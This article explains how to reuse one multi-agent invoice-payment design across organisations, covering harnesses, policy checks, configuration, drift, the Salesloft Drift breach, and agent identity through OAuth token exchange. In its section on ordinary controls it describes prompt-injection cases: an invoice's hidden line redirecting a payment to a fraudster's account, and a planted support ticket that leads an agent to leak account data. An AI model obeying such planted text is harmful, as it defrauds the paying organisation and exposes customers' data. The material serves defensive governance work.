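# Using one enterprise AI agent design in many organisations: permissions, policy checks, audit records and drift detection

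## How an enterprise agent system works

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice replies with text, whereas an agent can look up the purchase order, compare the amounts and enter a payment in the accounting system. No programmer has fixed these steps or their order in advance. The definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) centres on the language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the task is running.

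Companies also divide work among agents. A multi-agent workflow is a business process in which several agents pass work or instructions to one another. These workflows take effort to build, so a company that has one will want to reuse it in a subsidiary or another country, and a vendor will want to sell it to other customers. The software is fairly easy to move, but approval rules, accounting systems and the people authorised to sign off differ from place to place, so a reused design has to allow for those differences.

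The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an article on the same survey, puts IT highest, at 12% of all respondents. Large-scale invoice handling by agents must therefore be rarer than large-scale agent use overall.

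Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% had reached scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments, 43% were expanding theirs and 42% were testing small numbers of agents. These shares add up to 100%, so the 15% is probably a share of companies that had already started using agents, not of all companies. In both this survey and McKinsey's, respondents reported on their own employers, and both firms sell advice on adopting AI. A respondent to McKinsey's survey can also report "scaling" without having an agent in production, meaning one that acts unattended in a live business system.

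### An invoice workflow at two organisations

For example, a company might use three agents to process supplier invoices. A reader agent opens each invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank account. A checker agent compares these with the purchase order and the supplier's record. If everything matches, a payer agent prepares the payment in the accounting system.

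Two organisations run this workflow. Organisation A requires a person's approval for payments above 10,000 euros, and organisation B requires it above 2,500 euros. An invoice for 6,200 euros therefore goes through without approval at A but waits for a manager's approval at B. Their accounting systems also have different logins and error messages, and A's may require a supplier number where B's requires a tax number.

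The common design is the part of the system that is the same in every organisation. In this example, it includes how the three agents divide the work, the instructions for comparing an invoice with a purchase order, and the format in which one agent passes its result to the next. The local configuration is the rules, limits, permissions and connections that one organisation sets for itself, such as B's 2,500-euro limit and the link to B's accounting system.

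### From the model's proposal to a payment

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Some engineers say "scaffold" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the confusion over the two words.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness gathers the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into a prompt, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and keeps the growing history within the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, so a detail from early in a run may be missing from the model's later prompts.

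A tool call is a request by an agent that a program do something, such as read a record or send a payment. Suppose that the checker agent at organisation B has passed the invoice for 6,200 euros. The next steps are these:

1. The harness assembles a prompt for the payer agent. It contains the agent's standing instructions, a list of tools with the fields that each one takes, and the checker's result.
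2. The model returns a request in a fixed format. The request names a tool, say "create payment", and fills in the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. Nothing has happened in the accounting system yet.
3. The harness reads the request. At this point a policy check (a decision to allow the action, block it or send it to a person) can intervene, and B's rule sends this one to a manager.
4. The manager approves, and a program with its own login to the accounting system creates the payment. Only now does the business system change.
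5. The accounting system returns a confirmation or an error. The harness adds that to the prompt and calls the model again, and the loop goes on until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it.

*How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this loop without the policy check or the manager. The model "never runs anything on its own" and receives only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the proposal and the effect, which helps anyone who wants to control an agent.

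That software does not always belong to the company using the agent. Some Anthropic tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's application sees the response. An organisation therefore cannot insert its own check during such a call and can only decide beforehand whether to switch the tool on.

The loop ends with a message from the model, and that message is weak evidence of what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent reports that it booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if the payer agent reports "payment prepared", the accounting system is the place to check whether it was.

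### Connections to tools and to other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as databases, files and business software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors and frameworks find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results.

In the invoice workflow, the payer agent could reach the accounting system through an MCP server, a program that offers the system's operations as tools. If each accounting system has its own server, the agent's side of the connection can stay nearly the same at A and B. The July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows that a request carries the tool's name in a header and the arguments in the body. A gateway, a program that all the traffic passes through, can therefore refuse "create payment" to the reader agent without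 reading the body. It would have to read the body to apply a 2,500-euro limit, because the amount is there.

The same release lets a tool request input, such as a confirmation, in the middle of a call. The server replies that it needs the input, and the client software repeats the original call with the answer attached. Organisation B could use this for its approvals, but the answer comes from the client software, so B would still have to make sure that someone with the authority to approve had given it.

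MCP connections also need to be monitored separately. Bolin explains that in Codex, the harness's file and network restrictions cover only its built-in command-line tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own. An MCP server can also change its list of tools while an agent is running, so the payer agent's tools today may differ from those a security team reviewed last month.

In A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) dates the first stable version to March 2026, with signed cards that let the reader of a card verify an agent's identity. The foundation, which hosts and promotes the protocol, reports production use in supply chains and financial services but gives no volumes or error rates to support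 the claim.

A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes MCP as a protocol for connecting agents to tools with structured inputs and outputs, and A2A as a protocol for independent agents that work together as peers, often without seeing each other's internal workings. The three invoice agents may not need A2A if they run in one harness, which can pass each result to the next agent. A2A becomes useful if organisation B replaces the checker with another vendor's agent.

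### Why ordinary software controls fall short

Accounting systems have long had user permissions and approval limits, and these still work when an agent makes the request. A login without the right to create payments cannot create one, whatever the model outputs. But conventional controls are designed for workflows whose steps someone can list and test in advance.

An agent that receives the same input twice may take different steps. Kaptein and colleagues, who have ties to a company called Kyvvu, report that runs can take anything from a handful of steps to thousands, but their preprint is conceptual and includes no experiments. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. One clean test run of the payer agent is thus poor evidence that it will handle the next hundred invoices correctly.

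An agent's instructions and the documents it works on reach the model in the same prompt, and the model may mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this weakness. For example, a fraudster could add a line of tiny print to an invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its record is out of date. If the checker agent accepts this and the payer agent uses the new account, the fraudster receives the money without breaking into any system. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer service agent with permission to read tickets and answer queries retrieves a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. They give no figures on how often such attacks succeed.

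Harnesses are designed to keep instructions separate from other material. In the interface that Codex uses, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and system and developer messages carry more weight than user messages. This weighting helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't treat material as instructions.

With several agents, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the reader agent misreads one digit of the invoice number on the second copy. The amount still fits a purchase order that covers several deliveries, and the bank account matches the supplier's record, so the checker finds nothing wrong and the payer prepares a second payment. Anthropic notes that mistakes can propagate and compound when agents work over many steps, but does not measure how often this happens. As a rough calculation, if each of the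 three agents handled 98% of invoices correctly and no agent ever caught another's mistake, about 94% would come out right, leaving about 59 errors per thousand invoices. A good checker would reduce that number, but agents that share a model may make the same mistakes and so might catch fewer errors than their designer hopes.

Kaptein and colleagues note that writing the rules into the prompt makes violations less likely, but doesn't block a prohibited action if the model proposes it anyway. Access control does block actions, but most implementations don't consider the agent's earlier actions. For example, a rule that lets the payer agent create payments of up to 2,500 euros would also let it settle a 4,800-euro invoice in two halves. Some accounting systems would catch this by matching payments to invoices, so some organisations are more exposed than others.

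Practitioners give similar advice. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a report by the cloud provider AWS, which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. The report recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". AWS sells services for running agents, and its interviews record opinion and experience, not failure rates. However, the advice also follows from how a tool call works, because the harness and the business system can refuse a request even when the agent ignores the instructions in its prompt.

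### What can change, and who changes it

The behaviour of the invoice workflow at organisation B depends on four things, and each can change while the others stay as they were.

| Part | In the invoice workflow | A change to this part alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The language model behind the three agents | The provider releases a new version |
| Harness | The software that builds prompts and runs tool calls | A developer alters how it shortens a long history |
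| Common design | The three roles, the shared instructions, the form of each handoff | The design team rewrites the checker's instructions for A and B |
| Local configuration | B's approval limit, permissions and accounting connection | B raises its limit from 2,500 to 5,000 euros |

The model and the harness are usually part of the common design too, in that A and B run the same ones. They have separate names here because another company often supplies them and updates them on its own schedule.

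Codex is a real example of the split between common and local. OpenAI ships a set of instructions inside the program, and each user has a configuration file that can add further instructions and connect MCP servers. The file can also replace the shipped instructions entirely, as Bolin notes, so a local setting can remove something the designers treated as common. The shipped instructions are also specific to each model, so switching models may change them even if the user changes nothing else.

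Anthropic points out that any test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together, so it is easy to credit or blame the wrong one. A single anecdote on the blog of Arize, a software vendor, illustrates this. An Anthropic engineer named Buleandra compared two models on a task with database queries, and the newer one looked so much better that he was about to send the result to the company's researchers. He then read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add a clause limiting the number of rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once he repaired the harness.

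For the invoice workflow, this means recording the version of all four parts for every run. If the payer agent at B begins to send twice as many invoices to managers, B may have lowered its limit, the design team may have rewritten an instruction, or the provider may have updated the model. The increase counts as behavioural drift if nobody intended or approved it. Without the version numbers, B's staff would have little information to help them find the cause.

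## Deciding what stays common and what each organisation sets

Before organisation B can adopt the invoice workflow that A already runs, someone has to decide which parts B takes over unchanged. Some parts are easy to place. An approval rule is harder, because A and B share its general form but not its details. The following procedure deals with both:

1. List the parts of the system, and split any part that mixes something general with something particular. An approval rule splits into its wording and the amount above which it applies.
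2. For each part, ask whether the right choice depends on local law, on the systems of record (the databases an organisation treats as authoritative, such as its accounting system), on lines of authority, or on how much error the organisation will tolerate.
3. If the answer is no to all four, put the part in the common design. If any answer is yes, leave it to the organisation.
4. For each local part, name the person who decides it. At B, the finance director should set the approval limit, even if an IT administrator types it in.
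5. Go through the list again whenever an organisation replaces its accounting system, enters a new country or reorganises its finance department.

The table applies this to A and B. A connector is the program that links the agents to one business system, and the policy engine is the program that runs the policy checks. The retention periods and percentages are invented for the example.

| Part | Depends on | Common design | Organisation A | Organisation B |
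| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | None of the four | Same software, same version | – | – |
| Connectors | Systems of record | The list of operations, such as "create payment" | A's accounting system, which requires a supplier number | B's accounting system, which requires a tax number |
| Policy engine | None of the four | Same software, same version | – | – |
| Rule templates | Usually none | "Payments above X need approval by a second person" | – | – |
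| Limits | Authority, tolerance for error | A blank field for X | 10,000 euros | 2,500 euros |
| Identities | Authority | Each agent has its own login | Logins and approvers from A's staff directory | Logins and approvers from B's staff directory |
| Log retention | Law | The format of the records | 7 years | 10 years |
| Test cases | Systems of record, authority, tolerance for error | Duplicate invoice, changed bank account | Invoices just below and above 10,000 euros | Invoices just below and above 2,500 euros |
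| Baselines | All four | What to measure, such as the share of invoices sent to a manager | 4% sent to a manager | 19% sent to a manager |

An entry can move from common to organisation-specific. For example, if the law required B to keep invoice data in its own country, B would need its own copy of the harness and the policy engine on local servers, though the code could stay the same.

Some test cases can't be shared, because the correct result depends on each organisation's own limits. For example, one of A's tests passes if a 6,200-euro invoice goes through without approval. At B, that test would pass only if B's limit were wrong. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* lists using generic evaluation criteria for all agents as a common mistake. That guidance is about agents with different jobs, and AWS sells an evaluation service, but the objection applies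 equally to one agent at two organisations.

The preprint *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested how well its method for evaluating agent conversations carries over to a different domain and different users, using 60 Chinese conversations with a general-purpose assistant. The prompt that extracts data from each conversation ran without changes, but the keyword rules did much worse. Their precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) fell from 0.94 to 0.75, and their recall (the share of real cases they caught) fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The sample is small, but the result suggests that each organisation should set its own keyword lists. If the checker agent relies on phrases that A's suppliers use for credit notes, B should test those phrases on its own invoices before using them.

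### One rule template, two values

Kaptein and colleagues propose that an organisation keep a library of rule templates with blanks to fill in. Their examples cover approvals, sensitive data, information barriers and the maximum number of steps in a run. A compliance officer picks a template and sets its values, which takes judgement about the organisation's rules but no programming. Their proposal is for a single organisation, but when several use the same agent design, the templates can be part of that common design and each organisation can set the values in its local configuration.

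The rule "Payments above X need approval by a second person" leaves more to decide than the value of X. Someone must also decide who counts as a second person, whether two payments to the same supplier on one day count as one, and whether X applies before or after tax. For example, an invoice for 2,400 euros comes to 2,904 euros with 21% value-added tax, so at B it needs approval only if X applies to the amount with tax included. If B sets X but accepts A's answers to the other questions, it adopts part of A's finance policy.

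Suppose nobody at B sets X, so A's limit of 10,000 euros stays in place. The 6,200-euro invoice goes through without a manager's approval, and so does every other invoice between 2,500 and 10,000 euros. No program reports an error, and the records look correct because the policy engine compared each payment with a limit and allowed it. B would find the mistake only by comparing the setting with its written finance policy, or after a bad payment.

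The reverse mistake is easier to notice. If A inherited B's limit, its managers would receive many more requests and would probably complain. Until they did, they might approve requests without reading them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that any reviewer with too many requests and too little time may do this. Some other leftover settings fail immediately. For example, A's login will not work in B's accounting system.

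A sensible precaution is to ship the template with X blank and have the policy engine block the payer agent from starting until B fills it in. Kaptein and colleagues describe a design that already rejects an agent that lacks a documented purpose, risk classification or owner, and the same check could cover limits. But an installer could still fill the blank with A's number, so B also needs a named person responsible for the value.

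### The case for a single design and the case against

When organisations share one design, a repair to it helps all of them. If the checker agent misses duplicate invoices and only A notices, the design team can correct the agent's instructions once, and B benefits too. Reviewers also have less to learn, because an auditor who has worked through A's records will recognise the format of B's.

Evidence about errors also accumulates faster when organisations share a design. If an agent handles n invoices without a wrong payment, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 invoices without a wrong payment at B, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ten organisations with 300 such invoices each would bring the limit down to 0.1%, but only for their average rate. That average would also be 0.1% if B's rate were 1% and the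 other nine had no errors. B can therefore rely on the pooled results only to the extent that its invoices resemble those of the other organisations.

The main argument against a single design is that it spreads flaws as easily as repairs. Kaptein and colleagues note that a rule change takes effect for all agents immediately. If A and B shared a policy engine, a mistaken edit to a template would affect both at once, unless the design team released edits to one organisation at a time.

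A common design can also contain assumptions that nobody wrote down. Perhaps every purchase at A has a purchase order, so the checker's instructions assume there is one. B pays its rent and electricity without purchase orders, so the checker might reject those invoices or match them to whichever order looks closest. The sorting procedure can miss such assumptions because the designers can only ask their four questions about parts they have listed. Running the workflow on a few hundred of B's past invoices, with payments switched off, would be more likely to expose them.

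### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers exploited Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to reach the data of many companies. The product's name is unrelated to behavioural drift. Customers could link Drift to their own systems, including their customer records in Salesforce. Many of these links relied on OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program act in another without a password.

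*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report by investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant, says that the attackers used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. The investigators found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

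The break-in had started months earlier. According to Mandiant's findings, as summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Because the supplier held credentials for many customers, the attackers did not have to break into each company separately.

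Local choices affected how exposed a customer was. Sophos, a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce and reported that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). But some customers without that connection were still exposed. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised.

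The response shows the strength and limits of central repair. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens. This did not cover keys that customers managed themselves to connect other applications, and Clari/Salesloft told those customers to revoke the keys in each application. Salesloft took Drift offline for every customer on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, though some integrations were not yet available.

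The breach is evidence of the danger of one supplier holding many organisations' credentials. It provides little evidence about shared instructions or a shared model, because nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the attackers manipulated a language model. A and B could run identical code and still keep their payment credentials separate.

### Which deployments suit which approach

A single design fits subsidiaries of one company that use the same accounting system and answer to the same finance department. It also fits work that people can easily undo, such as sorting incoming invoices, if the supplier can repair faults quickly. Separate designs make more sense where payments are hard to recall, where a simultaneous outage at every organisation would be intolerable, or where organisations need so many local exceptions that they would share little of the design. Separate designs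 cost more because each organisation needs people who understand its version.

Many deployments could mix the two. B might use the common reader and checker agents but build its own payer. A flaw in the shared agents could then produce a wrong recommendation, but no payment could go out without passing through B's own software.

A shared design also doesn't require a shared installation. *Securing the Agent* (2026) presents a framework that serves several organisations from one installation while keeping their data separate. The paper describes the framework as unnecessary for a deployment with a single organisation, or for organisations that already have isolated infrastructure.

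### Evidence from real organisations

No published study appears to have run one agent design in several real organisations and reported the results for each, though some have done part of this.

The largest study, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), randomised access to Microsoft's office assistant among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. On average, 38% of workers with a licence used it in a given week, but the average at individual firms ranged from 9% to 75%. Workers with a licence spent about 12 fewer minutes a week reading email. Their time in meetings did not change significantly overall, and as many firms had significant decreases as significant increases. The assistant mostly summarised and drafted text for people, so the study is weak evidence about agents that make payments. The researchers work for Microsoft, and firms differed in how they chose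 participants, which may explain some of the spread in use.

*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested one two-stage method on past emergency visits at two American medical centres, Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt. A language model summarised each visit, then estimated whether the patient would return and be admitted within nine days. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random patient who did return above a random one who did not (0.5 is chance). At Weill Cornell, the language model scored 0.746 and the best conventional method scored 0.723. At Vanderbilt, the language model scored 0.789 and a simple statistical model scored 0.799, a difference that was not significant.

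The preprint suggests that Vanderbilt's structured records already captured most of the useful information. That is plausible, but the two centres used different commercial models, and the Vanderbilt sample had only 106 return admissions against Weill Cornell's 1,247, so a gain as small as Weill Cornell's could easily have gone unnoticed there. When both centres used the same open model, it scored below the best conventional method at each. The preprint also tested a fixed prediction method, not an agent. B should still follow its advice and, before adopting a design that worked elsewhere, compare it with the simplest method that works on B's own records.

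*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises a University of Chicago study for Cursor, which sells a coding agent. On average, companies merged 39% more proposed code changes after the agent became the default, with no significant change in how often they reversed them. LeadDev reports that the figure is based on 24 organisations using Cursor and eight that were not. Without a breakdown, a new customer can't tell how widely results varied among the 24.

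Averages like this can mislead, according to the review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the most experienced sometimes did worse work. A company with a veteran support team should therefore expect a smaller gain than 15%.

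Research on deployed agents has mostly studied a variety of systems, and nobody has published a comparison of one design across many organisations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 case studies, 14 of them in full production, chosen for their diversity. Fifteen of the systems serve outside enterprise customers, so some suppliers may already hold the data for such a comparison. The framework in *Securing the Agent* runs at companies in five sectors, including insurance and telecommunications, but the paper evaluates it on synthetic data. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) uses 852 tasks from real work sessions at a single enterprise and cautions that its results may not represent all organisations.

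Results across a benchmark's domains are weak evidence of how a design will perform across organisations. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), for example, the average success rate of sixteen models was 56% in customer support and 77% in travel. That gap reflects different tasks, whereas A and B give the agent the same task with different records, permissions and unwritten exceptions. A design could do well in every domain and still fail on B's rent invoices.

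### What the supplier and the deploying organisation owe each other

With so little evidence on transfer, B has to find out for itself whether the design works there, and it needs the supplier's cooperation to do so. A contract could divide the work like this:

| Matter | Supplier | Deploying organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | Announces each new version of the model, harness, shared instructions and tools, with a date | Records the date and runs its own test cases |
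| Delaying an update | Keeps the old version running for an agreed period | Accepts the update or reports a problem before the period ends |
| Access to evidence | Provides traces, and test results for each version | Keeps its own accounting and access logs |
| Incidents | Tells every customer and revokes the credentials it holds | Revokes the credentials it manages and searches its logs |

Suppliers already give some kinds of notice. For example, Clari/Salesloft announces new subprocessors (outside companies that handle customer data for it) with a start date and a Q&A document. B also needs notice of changes that could affect the agents' behaviour, because it can't record a new version it doesn't know about.

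The right to delay needs an exception for urgent security repairs. If Drift's customers had been able to postpone the revocation of their tokens, the attackers could have kept using those tokens. For ordinary updates, a delay of perhaps 30 days would give B time to run its tests. The supplier may be unable to promise a much longer delay if another company provides the model and plans to retire the old version.

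Before it signs, B should find out what evidence it can get. Kaptein and colleagues point out that some outside agent services give customers logs but no way to intercept an action. Logs are still valuable after an incident. Salesloft published the network addresses that Drift legitimately used and addresses linked to the attackers so that customers could search for suspicious connections, but only customers who had kept their logs could use the list.

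A contract also has to specify who pays when a shared flaw causes a loss at B. Kaptein and colleagues leave trust, liability and information sharing between organisations as open problems.

### What a certificate covers

A supplier may offer a certificate in place of some of this evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI (its "AI management system"). An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements within a stated scope.

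Such a certificate is useful evidence that the supplier has a process for assessing risks and handling changes. It doesn't measure how often the payer agent makes mistakes or cover how B configures the product. B's limit could still be 10,000 euros, and its approver could have left the company last year. B should check the certificate's dates and whether its scope includes the product. If B obtained its own certificate with the invoice workflow in scope, the auditor would examine how B manages its settings, but probably only a sample of them.

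Periodic audits also leave gaps. Clari/Salesloft's trust centre lists annual outside audits and annual penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. Mandiant dated the start of the Drift intrusion to 22 March 2025, and the thefts from Salesforce came in August, so both could have happened between two annual audits.

Testing a single setting directly takes little effort and is more informative than a certificate. B can submit a test invoice for 2,600 euros and check in its accounting system whether the payment is waiting for a manager.

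## Giving each agent an identity and limited permissions

An approval limit works only if B's systems can identify who is requesting a payment. If the payer agent logs in with the finance director's password, the accounting system applies the director's permissions to every request the agent makes. B must therefore decide which agent acts for which person, and how much of that person's authority the agent receives. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems, identity binding and delegation.

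### From a list of agents to revocation

B can work through these steps in order:

1. List every agent, including any that a department set up without telling IT. Record what each one is for and which systems it can reach.
2. Name an owner for each agent, a person who answers for what it may do. At B this could be the head of accounts payable. If that person leaves, someone else has to take over the same day.
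3. Give each agent its own identity, with its own keys, so that B's systems treat the reader, the checker and the payer as three separate users.
4. Grant only what the task needs. The reader can open the invoice inbox, the checker can read purchase orders and supplier records, and the payer can create payments. None of them can change a supplier's bank account.
5. Set an expiry for every permission. A credential for one payment might last two minutes, and the payer's general permission to create payments might lapse after 90 days unless its owner renews it.
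6. Compare permissions with use. If the checker hasn't opened the contract archive in three months, remove its access.
7. Revoke access when an agent retires or misbehaves. Rehearse this beforehand and time it.

Limiting permissions to what a task needs is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody can list the agent's steps in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks reviewers how to do this. B could start with the permissions that the agents used in trial runs with payments switched off, and add others when a real invoice needs them. But frequent requests for access can lead people to approve them carelessly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, compares this problem to attacks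 in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one.

The person who makes a request is not always the agent's owner. Several employees may use the same finance agent, according to an SC Media report on the views of the identity-security vendor aizome. B's records therefore need to name both the owner, who decided what the agent may do, and the employee who requested the task.

Government advice is similar. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on agents on 1 May with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates. In one of the guidance's scenarios, described by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with excessive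 permissions approves payments while its actions look legitimate in the audit logs.

Many companies are not confident that they can list all their agents. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 306 security executives in six countries, a third of them in the UK. Only 47% were confident that they could identify every agent in their organisation, and 46% that they could control what those agents reach. Fewer than 30% "strongly" agreed in either case. At 21% of organisations, agents used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and 20% left credentials and permissions to whichever team had deployed the agent. Of the respondents, 26% said they could withdraw an agent's access within minutes, while 5% said they could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

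Okta sells identity software, including a product for AI agents, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. The 47% also measures executives' confidence, which may be wrong. Okta reports that half of the organisations with "advanced" governance could revoke access within minutes. However, respondents chose their own category, and the description of "advanced" already included automated, real-time access controls, so the result is little evidence that better governance leads to faster revocation.

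### Three ways for an agent to log in

Suppose Visser, a clerk at B, starts the day's invoice run, and the payer agent creates a payment. How the agent signed in affects what B can learn from its log.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What B can establish | What B cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent uses Visser's login | "Visser created a payment" | Someone or something used Visser's login | Whether Visser or an agent created the payment, and which agent |
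| Several programs share a service account | "Finance service created a payment" | A program with the account's key created it | Which program, and at whose request |
| The agent has its own identity and acts on Visser's behalf | "Payer agent created a payment for Visser" | Which agent's credentials the request used, and whose authority | Whether Visser knew of this payment or would have agreed to it |

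Letting an agent use an employee's login is convenient, and NIST describes it as a common pattern. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop under her own account is doing the same thing, perhaps without realising she has made a choice. If the agent used Visser's login, she could later deny having made a payment, and B would have no good way to prove whether she had. The agent could also do anything else Visser can do, such as read her email or approve a colleague's expenses.

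A shared service account at least separates people from software. But if the key leaks, B cannot tell the thief from the agent, and changing the key interrupts every program that uses it. This kind of confusion seems widespread. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that more than two-thirds of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Aembit, could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity.

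Only the third arrangement lets B hold both the agent and the person to account, and even then B can tell from the log only that the request carried the payer's credentials. NIST explains that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth, reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a particular key.

If invoices arrive at night and the agents process them without Visser, the payer may have to act under its own account, which no other program uses. Its owner is then responsible for the payments. Anybody who can send an invoice to B can trigger such a run, so the payer's own limits should be tighter than Visser's.

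### Delegation with OAuth token exchange

OAuth is the framework behind the tokens in the Drift breach. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues tokens, and the business systems decide whether to accept them. Token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another. When the checker needs to read a purchase order for Visser, the exchange goes like this:

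1. Visser logs in and starts the run. The authorisation server issues a token with Visser as its subject, the person on whose behalf the work happens.
2. The checker sends the server this "subject token" together with an "actor token" that identifies the checker. It also names the system it wants to reach and the scope it wants, meaning the permitted actions.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the checker may act for Visser. Her token can carry a field called "may_act" that identifies who is eligible.
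4. The server issues a new token. It contains Visser as the subject, the checker as the actor, a scope and an expiry time.
5. The checker presents the new token to the purchase-order system, which verifies it and returns the record.

Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, in which the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the person. The actor token is optional, but a request with only Visser's token can produce only impersonation, which returns B to the situation in the first row of the table. So besides adopting token exchange, B has to make its server refuse requests without an actor token.

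The server should also check that Visser's token was meant for the agent presenting it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), which describes a design with both identities in one signed token, calls a mistake in this check the most common misconfiguration. In this mistake, the server looks for the name of the system the agent is trying to reach, when the token at this stage should carry the agent's name.

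### From the clerk to the checker to the payer

Suppose the run contains 40 invoices, each for at most 2,500 euros, so none needs a manager's approval. After the checker finishes with invoice 4471, which is for 1,800 euros, the payer exchanges the checker's token for one of its own.

| | Visser's token | Checker's token | Payer's token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Visser | Visser | Visser |
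| Current actor | None | Checker | Payer |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Checker |
| Scope | Read and pay the 40 invoices | Read the records for invoice 4471; pass on the right to pay it | Pay 1,800 euros for invoice 4471 to the account on record |
| Where it works | Invoice software | Purchase-order and supplier databases | Accounting system |
| Expiry | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

Each token permits less than the one before. If a line of tiny print in an invoice misleads the payer, it can pay at most 1,800 euros with this token, and only to an account that B already has on record. With Visser's full authority, it could pay up to 100,000 euros (40 times 2,500).

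In the table, the checker's token includes the right to make payments, although the checker should never pay anyone. If authority can only shrink along the chain, the checker must hold this right to pass it on to the payer. The checker can't use the right itself because its token doesn't work in the accounting system. B could instead have the harness obtain the payer's token directly from Visser's. The checker would then hold no payment rights, but the payer's token would contain no trace of the checker, and B would have to record that handoff elsewhere.

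Plain OAuth scopes are short strings such as "payments.create", with no standard place for an amount or an invoice number. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, for permissions that need this kind of detail.

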